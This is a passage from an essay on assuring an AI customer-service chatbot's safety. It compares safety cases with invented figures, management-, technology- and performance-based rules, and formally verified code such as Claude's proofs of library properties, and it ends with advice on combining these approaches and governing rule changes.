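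A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. For the electricity chatbot, the claim might be that it gives wrong power-cut advice to people who depend on medical equipment no more than 30 times a year, the limit set earlier. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30,000 conversations a year involve such a customer | Supplier's records; a sample of conversations | 30,000 |
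| The handover rule misses at most 3% of them | Test messages written by customers and carers | 900 |
| The chatbot gives wrong advice in at most 2% of those it keeps | Clinicians' grades | 18 |

Since 18 is less than 30, the claim is true if all three parts are. A reviewer can also see which part is weakest. If the chatbot gave wrong advice in 5 per cent of the missed conversations, there would be 45 cases, and the claim would be false. The break-even point is an error rate of 3.3 per cent. By the rule of three, the team would need about 90 realistic trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below that.

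The standard test of 2,000 ordinary conversations would have provided little evidence on this question, because only about 20 of them would involve somebody who depends on medical equipment, and the handover rule would probably miss at most one of those. A safety case directs testing towards the danger, which is its main advantage over a common test.

Safety cases also take a lot of staff time. If a good one takes 30 working days, producing one for each of Microsoft's roughly 2,500 generative AI releases in a year would occupy about 340 full-time staff. Producing them only for its 450 or so Sensitive Uses cases would occupy about 60.

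A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI team that has already announced its launch date is similarly tempted to start by assuming its product is safe. Someone outside the team should therefore try to refute the safety case and have the authority to reject it.

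### Regulating plans, safeguards or results

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's 2003 article on management-based regulation is a useful guide to when a regulator should check plans and when it should check results. They distinguished rules by whether they intervene when an organisation plans its work, when it carries the work out, or when the results appear. A company's central AI office, which in effect regulates the company's product teams, faces the same choice.

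| Type of rule | Example for the chatbot | When it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Write an impact assessment and act on it | Products differ and harm is hard to measure |
| Technology | Install the company's personal-data filter | Products are alike, so one safeguard suits them all |
| Performance | Give dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000 | Somebody can measure the result at a reasonable cost |

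AI products differ greatly and much of the harm they do is hard to measure, so it makes sense that companies rely mainly on management rules. The new disclosure laws in California and New York are also mostly checks on plans. But Coglianese and Lazer's argument does not support using management rules for everything. Hundreds of chatbots may share the same risk of leaking personal data, and a technology rule suits that risk. Testers can cheaply count wrong answers about polling places, so a performance rule would work well there.

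The same product can need all three types. A performance rule gives the most direct assurance, but even if a chatbot met its limit last year, that is only statistical evidence of how it will perform this year.

### What a real guarantee looks like

Software engineers can sometimes do better than statistics. Suppose the chatbot can give customers a credit for poor service, and the company wants to cap each credit at £50. The language model proposes an amount, x, and a separate piece of ordinary code pays

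credit = min(x, 50)

If x is 50 or less, the code pays x. If x is greater than 50, it pays 50. There are no other cases, so a single credit can never exceed £50, whatever the customer writes or the model outputs. Even a million tests would check at most a million of the infinitely many amounts this reasoning covers.

Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real software, with a computer checking each step. It used to be extremely slow; verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

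The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then proved these statements, patching some bugs along the way. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. Each proof shows that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

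Relying on these proofs doesn't require trusting Claude, because the kernel, a small program within the proof system Rocq, checked them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Most responsible-AI processes have no equivalent check, since a reviewer can accept a bad impact assessment.

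### The limits of the proofs

The guarantee holds only for programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering the complete run of an x86 program under Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

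A mistake in the model of the processor or of Linux could still undermine a valid proof. The proofs also don't establish that the libraries are free of other bugs. For example, a library that opens photographs could turn them all upside down without crashing, and the theorem would still be true. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the proved properties. Even seL4 and CompCert, the most famous verified systems, have had bugs.

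As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the harder task. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved to writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. A shared checklist has the same weakness, since completing it shows that a product is safe only if the items cover that product's risks.

### Why "this chatbot will not harm a user" is hard to prove

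To prove this about the electricity chatbot, someone would first have to define harm in terms a computer can check. Suppose two customers write, "The power is off. What should I do?" and the chatbot tells both to wait for it to come back. That advice may leave one customer with nothing worse than a cold dinner, but it could endanger the other's father, who is on an oxygen machine with an hour of battery left.

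The two messages are identical and so are the replies, but only one reply is dangerous, because of a difference between the houses that the program can't detect. Any rule based only on the message and the reply must allow both replies or forbid both. A theorem about harm would therefore need a mathematical model of customers' homes, their health and what they do after reading the advice, and that model would be mostly guesswork.

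The company could forbid the chatbot from giving anyone that reply. It could even prove that the chatbot always answers "Please phone us", which would rule out bad advice, but customers stuck in the phone queue during a storm could be worse off.

A narrower property is easier to prove. The company could write ordinary code that sends any message containing the word "ventilator" to a human agent, then prove that it always does. But a customer who writes "my husband's breathing machine" would still reach the chatbot. Adding that phrase to the code would cover her message but not the next customer's wording. Keles makes a similar point by comparing software to a car. Engineers can specify precisely what an engine should do, but there is no formula for a good seat, and the parts of a program closest to its users are more like the seat.

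### Combining the three approaches

A company does not have to choose one approach for the whole chatbot. It can match the evidence to each hazard.

| Hazard | Approach | What the company could promise |
|---|---|---|
| A credit above £50 | Formal proof of the payment code | No single credit will exceed £50, if the code runs as modelled |
| A leak of another customer's data | Core requirement shared by every chatbot | The chatbot has the standard access limits and filter, with a measured failure rate |
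| Wrong advice to somebody on an oxygen machine | Safety case for this chatbot | An estimated 18 cases a year, if three stated assumptions hold |

The core requirements should be few and rarely change, so that the company can compare products with each other and across years. Testing the finished product as customers will use it is a good candidate for a core requirement, because it makes sense for almost any AI release. Requirements for particular kinds of product can change as often as the evidence does. For the riskiest products, the team also has to make a separate case that each one is safe. The FDA reached a similar conclusion when it found that appraising a company could not replace every review of its devices.

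A public record of changes would preserve some of the discipline of a fixed process. For each change, the company would publish the old and new wording, the reason, and the approver's name. Anthropic already does much of this, and its board has to approve changes to the policy. But a public record would only show that a rule had been loosened for convenience, while a waiting period would discourage the company from loosening it. If a tighter rule took effect immediately and a looser one only after six months, a manager would gain nothing by weakening a rule the week before a launch.

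Sometimes a company needs to loosen a rule quickly to keep people safe. If the handover rule creates a two-hour queue during a storm, people could die if the company keeps the rule for six months. The company could allow a temporary exception that expires after a week unless somebody outside the product team renews it. If the company has to renew the same exception after every storm, the rule is probably wrong.
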